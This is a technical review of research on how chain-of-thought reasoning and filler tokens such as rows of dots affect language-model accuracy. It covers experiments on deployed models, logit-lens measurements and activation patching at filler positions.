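Russin and colleagues call their results with chain-of-thought prompting inconclusive. When they told models to write out each possible reading of the grid before answering, accuracy was significantly lower than without the instruction. Writing out the wrong reading may have made it more influential, much as the colour tool seemed to mislead people who spent longer on the wrong reading. The experiments show interference between two analogies, but they don't show that separate steps reduce it, in people or in language models.

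### More than one task in a prompt

Other tests suggest that interference between unrelated problems is often mild. *Evaluating LLMs with Multiple Problems at once* (2024) tested seven models on prompts that each contained several texts to classify. Accuracy generally declined as the number of texts grew, but it usually stayed at or above 90% of single-text accuracy. Errors were spread evenly across the list. The models did significantly worse when the same problems were presented in a different format, so the format can matter more than the number of problems.

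A loss of this size would still be visible in the two-analogy test. If accuracy on each problem fell from 80% to 72%, the chance of getting both right would fall from 64% to about 52%. But a model that labels a list of texts can write the labels one at a time, so it never has to combine the results in a single answer.

*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) kept the main problem the same and added a second task. It tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and scored only the answer to the main problem. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

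| Main problem | Alone | With three words to remember | With keywords to count | With extra arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics in words | 88.3 | 88.5 | 82.2 | 85.1 |
| Following a chain of facts | 97.2 | 95.9 | 94.8 | 94.3 |
| Analogies with a hidden rule | 45.0 | 38.5 | 40.8 | 38.6 |

Adding a second task usually did some harm, but the most similar task didn't always do the most. Counting keywords interfered more with mathematics problems than extra arithmetic did. The experiment didn't match the second tasks for difficulty, which the carbon and guitar comparison would require, so counting may just have been the harder task.

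Similarity mattered more when Gupta and colleagues varied the irrelevant problems around the main one. They kept the number of irrelevant problems constant and made them more like the main problem. This lowered accuracy in mathematics and especially in analogies, where each irrelevant problem suggested a competing rule. It didn't lower accuracy on chains of facts, because the names in the question showed which chain to follow. This suggests that similar material interferes mainly when the model can't easily identify the parts it needs.

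For two of the three problem types, shuffling the statements within each problem lowered accuracy more than adding a second task did. Accuracy fell from 89.5% to 76.3% in mathematics and from 49.7% to 29.0% in analogies. The communication account explains this loss more easily than the interference account does. Shuffling adds no content that could interfere, but it can put a statement before the fact it depends on, so the statement can't build on that fact.

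### What the training data made familiar

Chain of thought might also help because of how training data is structured. Prystawski, Li and Goodman proposed in 2023 that this structure is local, meaning that related things often appear together and distant ones rarely do. The data may include many statements that tungsten is element 74 and that carbon is element 6, but none that link the sum of those numbers to the names of the two elements. Writing out the steps would then replace one unfamiliar inference with several familiar ones.

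Russin and colleagues tested this idea by training transformers on artificial analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D". Each token had a place on a five-by-five grid, which the model wasn't shown and had to learn from the problems. The relation between two tokens was the step from one place to the other, so if B was two squares to the right of A, the answer D had to be two squares to the right of C. Each token also belonged to one of two groups, and nearly every training analogy used tokens from only one group.

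Without a chain, the trained models could solve new analogies within a group but had trouble with analogies between groups when those made up less than one in a thousand of the training problems. With a chain, they did well on these too. The chain first named the relation between A and B with a special token, then applied that relation to C. Training had included separate practice at applying a given relation to a given token, so both steps were familiar even in an unfamiliar problem.

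Neither serial depth nor crowding explains this result well. The models had twelve layers and could already solve analogies of the same form, with the same number of tokens, directly. The analogies differed in how familiar the combination was. The first step does pass the second a relation it needs, but this helps because of the model's training, not because one pass has too few layers.

However, the difficulty appeared only when fewer than one problem in a thousand crossed between the groups, and ordinary text is probably not so sharply divided on most topics. Results for real language models were mixed. On 60 analogies between words, five Llama models all did better when the two halves came from related subjects, such as murder : crime :: gun : weapon, than when they came from distant ones. Chain of thought tended to help with the distant analogies, but by varying amounts, and Llama 2 70B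 did worse on them when it used chain of thought.

The local-structure and interference explanations make opposite predictions for some questions. Two atomic numbers are more likely to appear together in training data than an atomic number and the number of strings on a guitar. If local structure explains the benefit of steps, direct answers should be easier for questions about tungsten and carbon, and steps should help more with questions about tungsten and a guitar. The interference explanation predicts the reverse. If both effects are real, they could partly cancel, so a study that found no effect of similarity wouldn't rule out either one.

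### Smaller choices at each step

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, offer another explanation. They treat answering a question as choosing one of m options, and argue that more options raise the error in two ways. With a fixed number of training examples, D, each option has fewer examples, so the nearest useful one is further away. The options also lie closer together, so the model's output has to change more sharply between them. If the inputs vary in d dimensions, each effect contributes a factor of m^(1/d), and the error grows as

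m^(2/d) · D^(−1/d)

A chain divides one large choice into several smaller ones, and the errors from each step add up. For a question with 64 possible answers and d = 4, answering at once gives an error proportional to √64, or 8. Two steps with eight options each give 2√8, or about 5.7. Six steps with two options each give 6√2, or about 8.5, which is worse than answering at once. The best number of options per step is e^(d/2), about 7.4 in this example, so the theory predicts that chains can be too long as well as too short.

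The comparison treats the formula's upper limit on error as the actual error of a direct answer, so it doesn't prove that steps reduce error. But small transformers trained on artificial tasks behaved as the theory predicts. Longer chains hurt their performance when each step had few options and improved it when each had many. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also made the fewest errors with chains of medium length, though Nadgir and colleagues don't regard their results with large models as definite proof of a best length.

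They also found that Qwen3-32B was much less uncertain about the next token in a written solution than about an answer it had to give immediately. This agrees with the theory, but many words in a solution are easy to predict for other reasons, for example because they repeat a number from the question.

The explanation requires communication, because an early choice can narrow a later one only if it is available at the later step. It doesn't require more layers than one pass has, and it doesn't explain why a row of identical dots would help. It also doesn't fit the tungsten question very well. There are 118 known elements, so each lookup is a choice among 118 numbers, while the sum of two atomic numbers has only 235 possible values. Writing out the lookups adds two large choices, so any gain on this question probably has another source.

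## Filler tokens in deployed models

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, give a model the extra positions of a chain of thought without its contents. Pfau and colleagues had to train small models before the dots helped. Other researchers have tried filler tokens on models that companies released for general use, without training them further.

For the tungsten question, the prompt would end with the question, fifty dots and the word "Answer:". The comparison prompt leaves out the dots. Both usually begin with a few solved examples in the same layout. If accuracy is higher with the dots, written intermediate results can't be the reason, but information passed through attention can be, because the model can use what it computed at earlier dots when it processes later ones.

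The researcher also has to stop the model from reasoning in words. The reliable way is to write the start of the model's reply, up to "Answer:", so that the model only has to fill in the answer. When Baherwani and colleagues instead asked Claude Opus 4.5 to count before answering arithmetic problems, it reasoned in words in about 60% of its replies. They discarded those replies, and accuracy on the rest was 67%, compared with 57% to 58% when they supplied the start of the reply. The model probably reasons more often on hard problems, so discarding those replies leaves a sample of easier ones. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the largest gain in their tests, 30 percentage points, but this figure is unreliable because the model's interface doesn't let researchers start the reply, and it reasoned in words in about 90% of its replies.

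### Almost no gain in 2023

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They replaced its chain of thought with groups of three periods, from none up to the length of the longest chain they had collected for the question. Accuracy didn't rise on any of the eight sets and fell slightly on two. They concluded that the model wasn't using the extra positions for helpful computation.

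A written chain raised accuracy by less than five points on six of these question sets and lowered it on a seventh, so filler had little gain to reproduce there. The exception was AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, where a chain raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. Filler produced none of that gain, so the gain depended on something in the chain's text. That may have been the intermediate results, or just words that determined what the model computed at each position.

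The Redwood note, from the same year, gave the models three solved examples and had them write the filler themselves, for instance by counting to 20. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did no better with filler and often made mistakes in writing it. For the GPT-3 models, the note used a finer measure, the probability of the correct answer, and still found no benefit. Those tests used multi-step problems from the Big-Bench Hard collection. The note's author later thought this was probably a poor choice, because many of the steps depend on each other and filler adds no serial depth.

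By contrast, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K rose by about ten percentage points, and a second prompt gave a similar result. It didn't improve on number sequences, and its results for addition and greatest common divisors showed no clear trend. The GSM8K gain was surprising because school mathematics problems also seem to require a series of dependent steps.

### Gains in later models

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance* that Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45% to 51% with filler on competition mathematics problems it had to answer immediately. If filler made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about four times in ten million (p = 4 × 10⁻⁷). The net gain equals about one in nine of the problems the model got wrong without filler.

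Repeating the problem had a similar effect, but a repeat isn't filler, because it contains the problem. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) compared repetition with filler on seven models in early 2025. Giving the whole prompt twice significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and never significantly reduced it. Padding the prompt with periods to the same length did not help.

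One of their tests shows what a second copy can add. The model reads a list of 50 names and then has to give the 25th. The question comes after the first copy of the list, so the model can look for the 25th name only as it reads the second copy. Repetition raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on this test from 21% to 97%. So the equal total gains from filler and repetition in Greenblatt's result don't mean that the two work the same way.

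It is harder to tell why the periods didn't help. The padded prompts included an instruction to ignore the periods, which may have kept the model from using them. DeepSeek V3, one of the seven models, did benefit from dots in experiments by Brauer and colleagues, whose solved examples also contained dots. Those experiments also used different questions, so either the prompt or the task could explain the different results.

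#### Questions with several hops

In a 2026 follow-up, Greenblatt tested models without a chain of thought on questions that require two or three linked lookups, or hops. A two-hop question might ask which element's atomic number equals the number of US states. The model has to find 50 before it can find tin. Asking for that element's symbol, Sn, adds a third hop. With 300 counting tokens, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions rose from 18% to 34%. Brauer and colleagues think his results overturn the earlier view that ordinary models can't use filler.

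This is a large gain on a task whose steps depend on one another, but it doesn't require extra serial depth. If the three hops succeed independently and equally often, a success rate of 57% per hop gives a final accuracy of 0.57³, or about 18%, and a rate of 70% gives about 34%. A moderate improvement in each lookup would therefore nearly double the final accuracy. Filler could produce that improvement by giving the model more attempts at each lookup, keeping the lookups apart, or letting the model finish the first hop in fewer layers.

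#### Which models gain

Filler does not help every model, even among recent ones. Baherwani and colleagues gave thirteen models the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler, on problems with five to seven nested arithmetic operations and on four-digit multiplication. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 11 points on the nested arithmetic and 10 on the multiplication. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7 points on multiplication and nothing on nested arithmetic, while GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B had no significant gain on either. Some models had little room to improve. GPT-5.5 solved 99.8% of the nested arithmetic problems without filler, although it was another model for which the researchers couldn't write the start of the reply.

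A model that gains nothing from counting may still gain from other filler. Compared with no filler, a fixed series of random numbers improved Qwen3-235B's multiplication when the prompt included ten solved examples, but worsened it when the prompt had none. Finding no gain from one kind of filler in one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model can't use extra positions.

### How much filler is best

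As filler tokens are added, accuracy usually levels off and then falls, which makes extra room a less natural explanation than it would be if accuracy rose steadily. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% on questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, and Brauer and colleagues found roughly the same accuracy anywhere between 100 and 500 filler items. Such a question needs one lookup and one addition. If filler helped only by keeping computations on separate tokens, a handful of filler tokens should be enough, unless the model distributes the computations among them very poorly.

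Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, measured how accuracy changes with filler length, using smaller models and much longer filler. They gave the models no solved examples and inserted characters such as spaces, periods and line breaks just before "Answer:". They scored multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D, so the models could not write any reasoning. The table shows percentage accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test of about 14,000 questions, with spaces as filler.

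| Spaces added | SmolLM2 1.7B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.6 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 78.7 | 82.5 |
| 16 | 39.8 | 57.5 | 66.0 | 78.2 | 82.7 |
| 64 | 43.9 | 57.0 | 67.0 | 78.2 | 82.7 |
| 256 | 43.7 | 57.8 | 67.1 | 77.6 | 82.6 |
| 1,024 | – | – | 64.4 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
| 4,096 | – | – | 27.5 | 48.7 | 27.3 |

With 4,096 spaces, two of the models scored close to chance. Jang and colleagues suggest that long runs of such characters are rare in training data, so the models never learned to handle them.

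Jang and colleagues also conclude that small models benefit most, because extra positions make up for having fewer parameters. The results for SmolLM2 fit this conclusion. On ARC, a set of science questions, 64 spaces raised its accuracy from 43% to 53%, and the largest gain with any filler was 12.4 points. But Gemma, the next smallest model, did worse on MMLU with every number of spaces. The largest model's gains were tiny. Its best gain on ARC with spaces was 0.17 points, or two questions out of 1,172, and the researchers tried many combinations of filler and length.

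SmolLM2's gain is too large to be chance, but it might have a cause other than extra computation. Weak models can favour one answer letter whatever the question. If adding spaces reduced that bias, accuracy would rise without any extra computation on the questions. A simple check would be to count how often the model chose each letter with and without spaces.

The same researchers tested OLMo 2, a model with 13 billion parameters, throughout its training. For most of pretraining, adding 64 line breaks lowered its accuracy on ARC. The line breaks began to help slightly only near the end, and after the model was trained to follow instructions, the gain was about one point. The ability to benefit from filler seems to develop late, which may be why the models of 2023 mostly lacked it. These results don't show what the later training taught the model to do with the filler.

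Jang and colleagues also report gains on mathematics, but they supplied the written rationales that came with those problems. Because the filler was added to a chain of thought, these results don't show what filler can do in place of one.

Few studies measure filler and written reasoning on the same problems. Lanham and colleagues found that written reasoning raised accuracy on AQuA by 15 points, while filler did not raise it. In the experiments with Qwen3-32B and related models (see the section on dependent steps), replacing a finished chain with filler removed most of the models' accuracy on competition mathematics. Baherwani and colleagues likewise describe their gains from filler as small compared with those from written reasoning on the same tasks. Filler has therefore not come close to replacing a chain of thought in deployed models, though a model that can't organise work across filler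 tokens might still use the same positions well when words guide it.

### Filler as a cue

Filler might help by acting as a cue that changes how the model responds, even if the model does no computation about the question on the filler tokens. A commenter on the Redwood note suggested that training GPT-4 as a chatbot might have made it worse at some mathematics, and that strange text might push it back towards its earlier behaviour.

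The commenter tried a related test on GPT-3.5, which tended to rhyme even when asked for a poem without rhymes. Only one of six poems was unrhymed, compared with four of five when about 30 lines of the repeated letter "a" came before the request. Because the letters came first, the model couldn't have used their positions to work on the request. Eleven poems are not much evidence, but they show what such an effect would look like.

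Larger tests have found that filler can make a model perform worse. Qwen3.5-397B multiplied four-digit numbers correctly 91% of the time when given ten solved examples. When Baherwani and colleagues used the names of animals or fruits as filler, its accuracy fell to almost zero because it wrote very long replies instead of short answers. This failure has little to do with the model's capacity for multiplication.

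Filler tokens placed before the question can't process the question, but they could still act as a general cue. Repeating the word "pause" after the question raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 9 points on multiplication and 7 on arithmetic. Putting the same words before the question changed accuracy by +1.6 and −1.6 points, which is within the range of chance. Removing the instruction that mentioned the filler also made no difference. Brauer and colleagues likewise found no gain for DeepSeek V3 or Kimi K2 when the filler came first. These results are good evidence that filler doesn't work by triggering a general change of mode in these models, although a cue might work only right before the answer.

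The evidence that filler can help in some way other than by computing about the question is stronger for Qwen3-235B. With no solved examples in the prompt, counting filler raised its multiplication accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. Accuracy was still 60.7% when the researchers blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, including the question, so the filler positions could not have multiplied the two numbers in that test.

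#### A shift in activations

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, propose a more specific explanation of why filler placed before the question can help. They inserted long strings of characters such as slashes between the general instructions and the question. All six models they tested improved on two sets of competition math problems, mostly by a few points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, rose from 72.3% to 74.6% on MATH-500.

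Their explanation starts from the fact that the weights an attention head gives to earlier positions must add up to one. Slashes receive a little of that weight, so all the other positions receive slightly less. Since the slashes are identical, they also contribute nearly the same vector each time. The output of attention at a word in the question therefore changes to roughly

λ · (old output) + constant

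where λ is a little below 1. Shi and colleagues argue that this change spreads out the values inside the rest of the first layer. Fewer values are close to zero, and more are large. Digits and mathematical operators have an unusually high share of values near zero, so the shift may make the symbols that matter most in a calculation easier for later layers to use.

To test this, they removed the slashes and directly moved some of the near-zero values in the first layer away from zero by random amounts.

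| Model and test | Unchanged | With meaningless tokens | With shifted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 72.4% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 43.0% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 24.4% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 11.1% | 13.3% | 13.3% |

So an improvement of about the same size is possible without extra positions. The slashes may still work differently, because two different changes can produce similar gains. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth more than three points. The researchers also chose suitable settings for both methods.

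The explanation doesn't easily apply to Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek V3. When filler comes after the question, the question's tokens can't attend to it, so their internal states don't change. The filler could change only the states of later tokens, including the one that produces the answer. Shi and colleagues also let their models write out solutions, so the slashes could have helped by improving the chain of thought. Their mechanism is an alternative explanation for the effect of filler at the start of a prompt, and a similar mechanism at the answer position might explain the Qwen3-235B result.

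### Why accuracy can't identify the cause

Even when a model does use filler tokens to compute something about the question, a rise in accuracy fits communication, extra capacity and reduced interference equally well. The shape of the accuracy curve does little to distinguish them. Suppose each position answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote of three positions is right 65% of the time, of five 68%, and of nine 73%. Repetition alone therefore produces a smooth rise, which would level off sooner if the positions tended to make the same mistakes. Reduced interference could produce an equally smooth rise. The earlier estimate of noise suggested a sudden benefit once a position is crowded, but some questions crowd a position more than others, and averaging over them would hide the jump.

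Comparing tasks provides slightly more evidence. Brauer and colleagues used 1,500 questions that require adding two facts, including the tungsten question. They also used systems of equations, such as "if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?", in which each step depends on the previous one.

| Task | DeepSeek V3, no filler | DeepSeek V3, filler | Kimi K2, no filler | Kimi K2, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
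| Sum of two facts | 21% | 24% | 27% | 36% |
| System of equations | 31% | 61% | 18% | 36% |

Gains are larger on the dependent steps, as the communication account would predict. If the interference account were right, the two lookups should benefit from separate positions, but for DeepSeek V3 they hardly did. With filler, the model was right about 72% of the time when a sum needed only one fact. If a second fact were equally easy and the lookups no longer interfered with each other, it should get about 0.72 × 0.72, or 52%, of the two-fact sums right. It got 24% right, so filler evidently didn't remove whatever makes two facts harder than one.

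That still doesn't rule out interference. The two tests used different facts, and the two-fact test ran on a compressed version of the model. Filler also can't supply a fact the model never learned, whereas the equations contain every number the model needs. The filler dots may also have failed to keep the lookups apart, in which case the low score would be a sign of interference.

With counting as filler, DeepSeek V3 went from wrong to right on 135 of the 1,500 sums, or 9%. Its overall accuracy rose by only about three points, so it must also have gone from right to wrong on many others. Extra room for computation alone doesn't obviously explain those losses, so the filler probably disrupts some computations while helping others.

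Running the carbon and guitar comparison with and without dots would be a sharper behavioural test, because only the interference account predicts that the dots would help more with the two atomic numbers.

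## Measurements inside the model at filler positions

Researchers can examine the internal states of models whose weights are public to learn what happens at filler positions, which a rise in accuracy doesn't show. Two papers from July 2026 do this. Brauer and colleagues find intermediate results at the filler positions of two large models, and show that the answers partly depend on these results. Baherwani and colleagues find that another model can gain from filler that has no access to the question.

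### Four tasks with known intermediate results

Brauer and colleagues chose questions whose intermediate results are single numbers or names, so they would know what to look for. They gave DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 five solved examples containing filler, then a question followed by filler.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
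| Sum of two facts | The atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Kimi K2 was given an easier version of the equations, so its equation results aren't comparable with DeepSeek's. Its successor, Kimi K2.5, learned to reason in words, but the researchers kept it from doing so by starting its reply with an empty reasoning section. K2.5 still gained 9 points on sums of two facts and 15 on equations.

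Kimi K2.5 also did better when it wrote the filler itself. Its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 39% with dots and to 46% with counting. These gains are less reliable than those with supplied filler, because here the researchers discarded the 29% of attempts that didn't follow the format. In most of those, the model skipped the dots and answered at once. If it did this mainly on easy questions, the remaining ones were harder than average.

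### From the question to the filler to the answer

Brauer and colleagues first measured which tokens the answer position attends to in sums with one fact. Between 70% and 90% of its attention goes to the instructions and solved examples, with or without filler. In DeepSeek V3 without filler, the question's share peaks at 15.8%, in layer 40. With filler, the question gets only 3% to 4% in that layer, while the filler gets 13% with ten dots and 18% with a hundred.

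The filler positions give 5% to 12% of their attention to the question in the middle layers. Late filler positions also give about 20% to earlier ones. Information could therefore pass from the question to the filler, between filler positions, and on to the answer.

Attention weights show which positions the model attends to, but not whether it gets useful information from them. A hundred extra positions would take some attention away from the question even if they held no information. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to find out what the filler positions hold, as Bharadwaj had already done with a small model trained on filler.

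### Where the two facts appear

A model normally converts only its final vector into scores for the tokens in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the vector h at any layer and position:

softmax(W · norm(h))

Here norm rescales the vector, the matrix W gives each token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For the tungsten question, the researchers could then check whether the most probable number was 74, 6 or 80.

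With ten dots as filler, the first fact was easiest to read from DeepSeek V3 at the label "Filler:", just before the dots. In layer 50, it was the most probable number there for 79% of the questions that the model answered correctly. The second fact was easiest to read at one of the dots, in layer 51, where it was the most probable number for 58% of those questions. The sum was easiest to read at the answer position, in layer 59, where it was the most probable number for 88%. Kimi K2 showed the same general pattern, as did DeepSeek V3 when the filler was counting or 50 dots.

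The model processes all the filler positions at layer 50 in the same forward pass, so it doesn't look up tungsten at one dot and then carbon at the next. The two facts become readable at almost the same layer, as we would expect if the lookups were independent, and the sum becomes readable eight or nine layers later.

The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer, which makes it unreliable in early layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced a refinement called the Jacobian lens. It replaces h with J · h, where the matrix J estimates how a small change at that layer affects the final layer, averaged over many texts. For DeepSeek V3, this lens picked out the same layer and position as the logit lens for all three numbers, and the percentages differed by at most two points. So the pattern probably isn't due to the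 choice of lens.

Without filler, the sum is still readable at the answer position when the model is right, but the two facts are harder to read and don't appear in separate places. We would expect this under the interference account, in which the lookups disturb each other when they have to share a position.

But the maps without filler cover only the end of the question and the answer position, so they include few positions where the facts could appear separately. The facts could still be separate at the words "tungsten" and "carbon", which the maps don't include. The filler may also hold copies of facts that the model looked up at those words, so reading 74 at a filler position doesn't show that the lookup happened there.

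The facts might also be hard to read at the answer position because the model combines them as soon as they arrive. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes something similar in Llama, on questions about which weekday comes a given number of days after another. The model copies the number of days to the last position at layer 15 and the starting day at about layer 18, the same layer where the answer appears there. Because the number always arrives first, the last position never holds the day without the number, so researchers can't isolate the day by replacing the state at that position, even if the two never interfere.

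A more serious difficulty for the interference account is that DeepSeek V3 gained only three points on these sums. The maps show each of the two facts most clearly in a different place, so the small gain doesn't seem to come from the filler failing to keep them apart.

### Transplanting the stored states

Even when 74 is found at a filler position, the answer may not depend on it. To test whether it does, Brauer and colleagues transplanted the filler's stored states from one run into another, a form of activation patching. At every layer, each position produces a key, which affects how much attention it receives, and a value, which is the information other positions get from it. The model stores both in the KV cache. Replacing them at the filler positions changes what the answer position can read there but leaves the question unchanged.

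Suppose the model has to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, but the filler states come from a run on iron and carbon. The answer for iron and carbon is 26 + 6 = 32. If the answer position uses the first fact stored in the filler, the transplant should make 32 more probable.

The researchers first transplanted whole filler regions of 100 dots. On 500 pairs of sums with the same given number but different facts, the other question's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the possible next tokens, and DeepSeek V3 gave that answer 13% of the time. On 409 pairs of equation problems, the other answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15, and the model gave it 6% of the time. The transplant changed the model's answer in 35% of these equation pairs, but usually to one that was wrong for both problems.

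For sums of two facts, they also tested whether the location within the filler matters. The prompts had 50 dots, and the surrounding label and punctuation brought the total to 53 filler positions. They counted a position as holding a fact if, in at least one layer, that fact was the most probable number in more than 15% of the correctly answered questions.

| Fact that differs | Positions transplanted | Places gained by the other answer | Other answer given |
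|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| First | The 12 that hold it | 65 | 4.4% |
| First | The remaining 41 | 12 | 0.0% |
| Second | All 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| Second | The 16 that hold it | 49 | 1.1% |
| Second | The remaining 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

Twelve positions therefore account for 93% of the first fact's effect, or 65 of the 70 places in rank. This is strong evidence that the logit lens finds numbers the model uses. However, the 93% measures only the change in rank, and even transplanting the whole filler region moved the other answer only from rank 88 to rank 18, so it usually remained well below the top.

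The answer position can still read the question directly, which may be why the transplants rarely replace the answer. Extra positions can matter much more in a model trained to depend on them. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studied a model trained to use six latent positions in place of written steps. Blocking the answer position from reading those positions and the markers around them reduced accuracy to 3.8%. Even in this model, the last number in the problem reached the answer position mostly directly, and only the intermediate result depended on the latent positions.

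The transplants show that the filler positions pass results to the answer position, which even an interference account of the tungsten question requires. They don't show that one filler position uses another's result.

They also don't show that each fact has its own positions. A position can hold the first fact in some questions and the second in others, or both at once. Brauer and colleagues counted a position for both facts if it passed the threshold for each. Their pairs always shared one of the two facts, so moving a position that held both would have had almost the same effect as moving one that held only the differing fact.

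A stricter test would use pairs in which both facts differ. Suppose a researcher takes filler states from a question about iron and oxygen (26 and 8) and transplants only those at the positions that hold the first fact. The most favoured new answer should be 26 + 6 = 32 if those positions hold nothing about the second fact, and 26 + 8 = 34 if they hold both.

### When the facts are there but the sum is missing

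DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 usually got the sum of two facts wrong, even with filler. Brauer and colleagues subtracted the average across questions from each number's scores, then added up the scores over all the filler positions and the second half of the layers. They checked whether the two highest-scoring numbers included the correct facts or the correct sum.

| Among the top two numbers | DeepSeek V3, right | DeepSeek V3, wrong | Kimi K2, right | Kimi K2, wrong |
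|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts | 34% | 55% | 72% | 82% |
| The sum | 22% | 2% | 11% | 1% |

Brauer and colleagues conclude that the models retrieved the facts but failed to add them. The higher figures for facts in wrong answers make it unlikely that failed lookups caused most of the errors, though they don't mean that retrieval worked better there, because a correct sum can take one of the two places. In the questions about capitals, however, the capital's name was less readable when the model was wrong, so the lookup itself probably failed in some of those cases.

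The missing sum shows that the addition went wrong somewhere, but not how. Near the last layer, the model's state mostly reflects the answer it is about to give, so a model about to answer 81 is unlikely to have the correct sum, 80, as its most probable number. In 45% of DeepSeek V3's wrong answers, at least one fact was also missing from the top two, although it could have been ranked slightly lower.

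This pattern counts against the simplest interference account, in which looking up 74 damages the lookup of 6. Interference could still occur at the answer position, when the model brings both numbers into one vector to add them. A communication failure would look the same, since a number can be readable at a dot without reaching the answer position in a form the model can add.

The model may also run out of layers before it can finish the addition. The facts are easiest to read at layers 50 and 51 of about 60, which leaves few layers for adding them. DeepSeek V3 does much better at adding one fact to a number in the prompt, perhaps because the given number is available from the start and only one has to be looked up. Brauer and colleagues cite earlier work on questions with two linked lookups, in which copying a late state back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of wrong answers.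 Writing out "74" would similarly make that number available to the early layers. But the model may be able to use the facts before the lens shows them most clearly, so we can't tell from the readings whether it runs out of layers.

The three models also differ in how clearly the filler holds the facts. Over several kinds and lengths of filler, both facts were among the top two numbers in 35% of DeepSeek V3's correct answers, 74% of Kimi K2's and 81% of Kimi K2.5's. The models' gains from filler were 3, 8 and 9 points, respectively. Clearer intermediate results may lead to larger gains, but both accounts would predict this, and the evidence comes from only three related models.

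### Equations whose steps depend on each other

DeepSeek V3 gained most on the equations. This is evidence for the communication account, because each step in an equation depends on the result of the one before. In the example in the table above, the model has to go from 51 to 102, then to 81, 243 and 164.

The filler held results from this chain. Brauer and colleagues looked for each number among the five highest-scoring ones and found the middle value (81 in the example) in 95% of correctly answered problems, the next product (243) in 86%, the answer in 65% and the first product (102) in 42%. The starting number appeared in only 22%, although it is in the prompt. So the filler mostly holds values the model has worked out, not copies of the question.

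The model might compute the whole chain separately at each dot, layer by layer, so these measurements don't show that it computed 81 at one dot and passed it to another to be multiplied by three. Without filler, the model already does the steps in one pass at the answer position, with the early values in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. With 25 dots, the same values appear in the same order of depth, but at many positions. When DeepSeek V3 writes out its reasoning instead, each value appears just before the model writes it.

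Brauer and colleagues say that filler looks more like the ordinary single pass spread over extra positions than like a written derivation. They compared the maps by eye on a single task, and they caution that this doesn't prove the two methods use different algorithms. The comparison is consistent with the argument in *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning* that filler widens the computation without adding layers. Four short steps can fit into 60 layers, and extra width could make each step more reliable.

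Besides having dependent steps, the equations are hard because each prompt defines several variables with meaningless names, some of them irrelevant to the question. The model has to find the right definitions among similar ones, and filler may help with that search. Researchers could separate the two difficulties by varying the number of irrelevant variables while keeping the chain the same length, and then varying the chain length while keeping the number of irrelevant variables fixed.

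The large gain may also be specific to these equations. The later DeepSeek V3.2 gained nothing from counting filler on Baherwani and colleagues' nested arithmetic, which also has dependent steps.

### Thirteen models and seventeen kinds of filler

Baherwani and colleagues could control the start of the reply for ten of their thirteen models. Of these, only Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly gained on nested arithmetic, by 9 to 11 points. The other seven, which have public weights, changed by −2.9 to +1.5 points, though four of them gained 3 to 7 points on multiplication. The figures for the remaining three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, may be distorted because the researchers had to discard replies that contained written reasoning.

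Outside researchers can't examine the internal states of the models that gained most on nested arithmetic. Baherwani and colleagues did their internal measurements on Qwen3-235B, which gained nothing from counting as filler on either task when given ten solved examples. It did gain from other filler and on a third task, which was to find how many variables are assigned a value in a short piece of code.

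They tried 17 kinds of filler on this model, including number sequences, lists of animals or colours, repeated dots and random tokens. On multiplication with ten solved examples, all 17 kinds helped at one of the filler lengths, by 2.1 points on average. With 100 tokens of filler, 12 helped and 5 hurt, for an average gain of 0.8 points. With no solved examples, the kinds differed much more. Random numbers and the digits of pi were among the worst without examples and among the best with them.

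Neither account explains this reversal well, because all the sequences provide roughly the same number of positions and none contains a result. If numbers in the filler interfered with numbers in the calculation, they should also do harm when there are examples.

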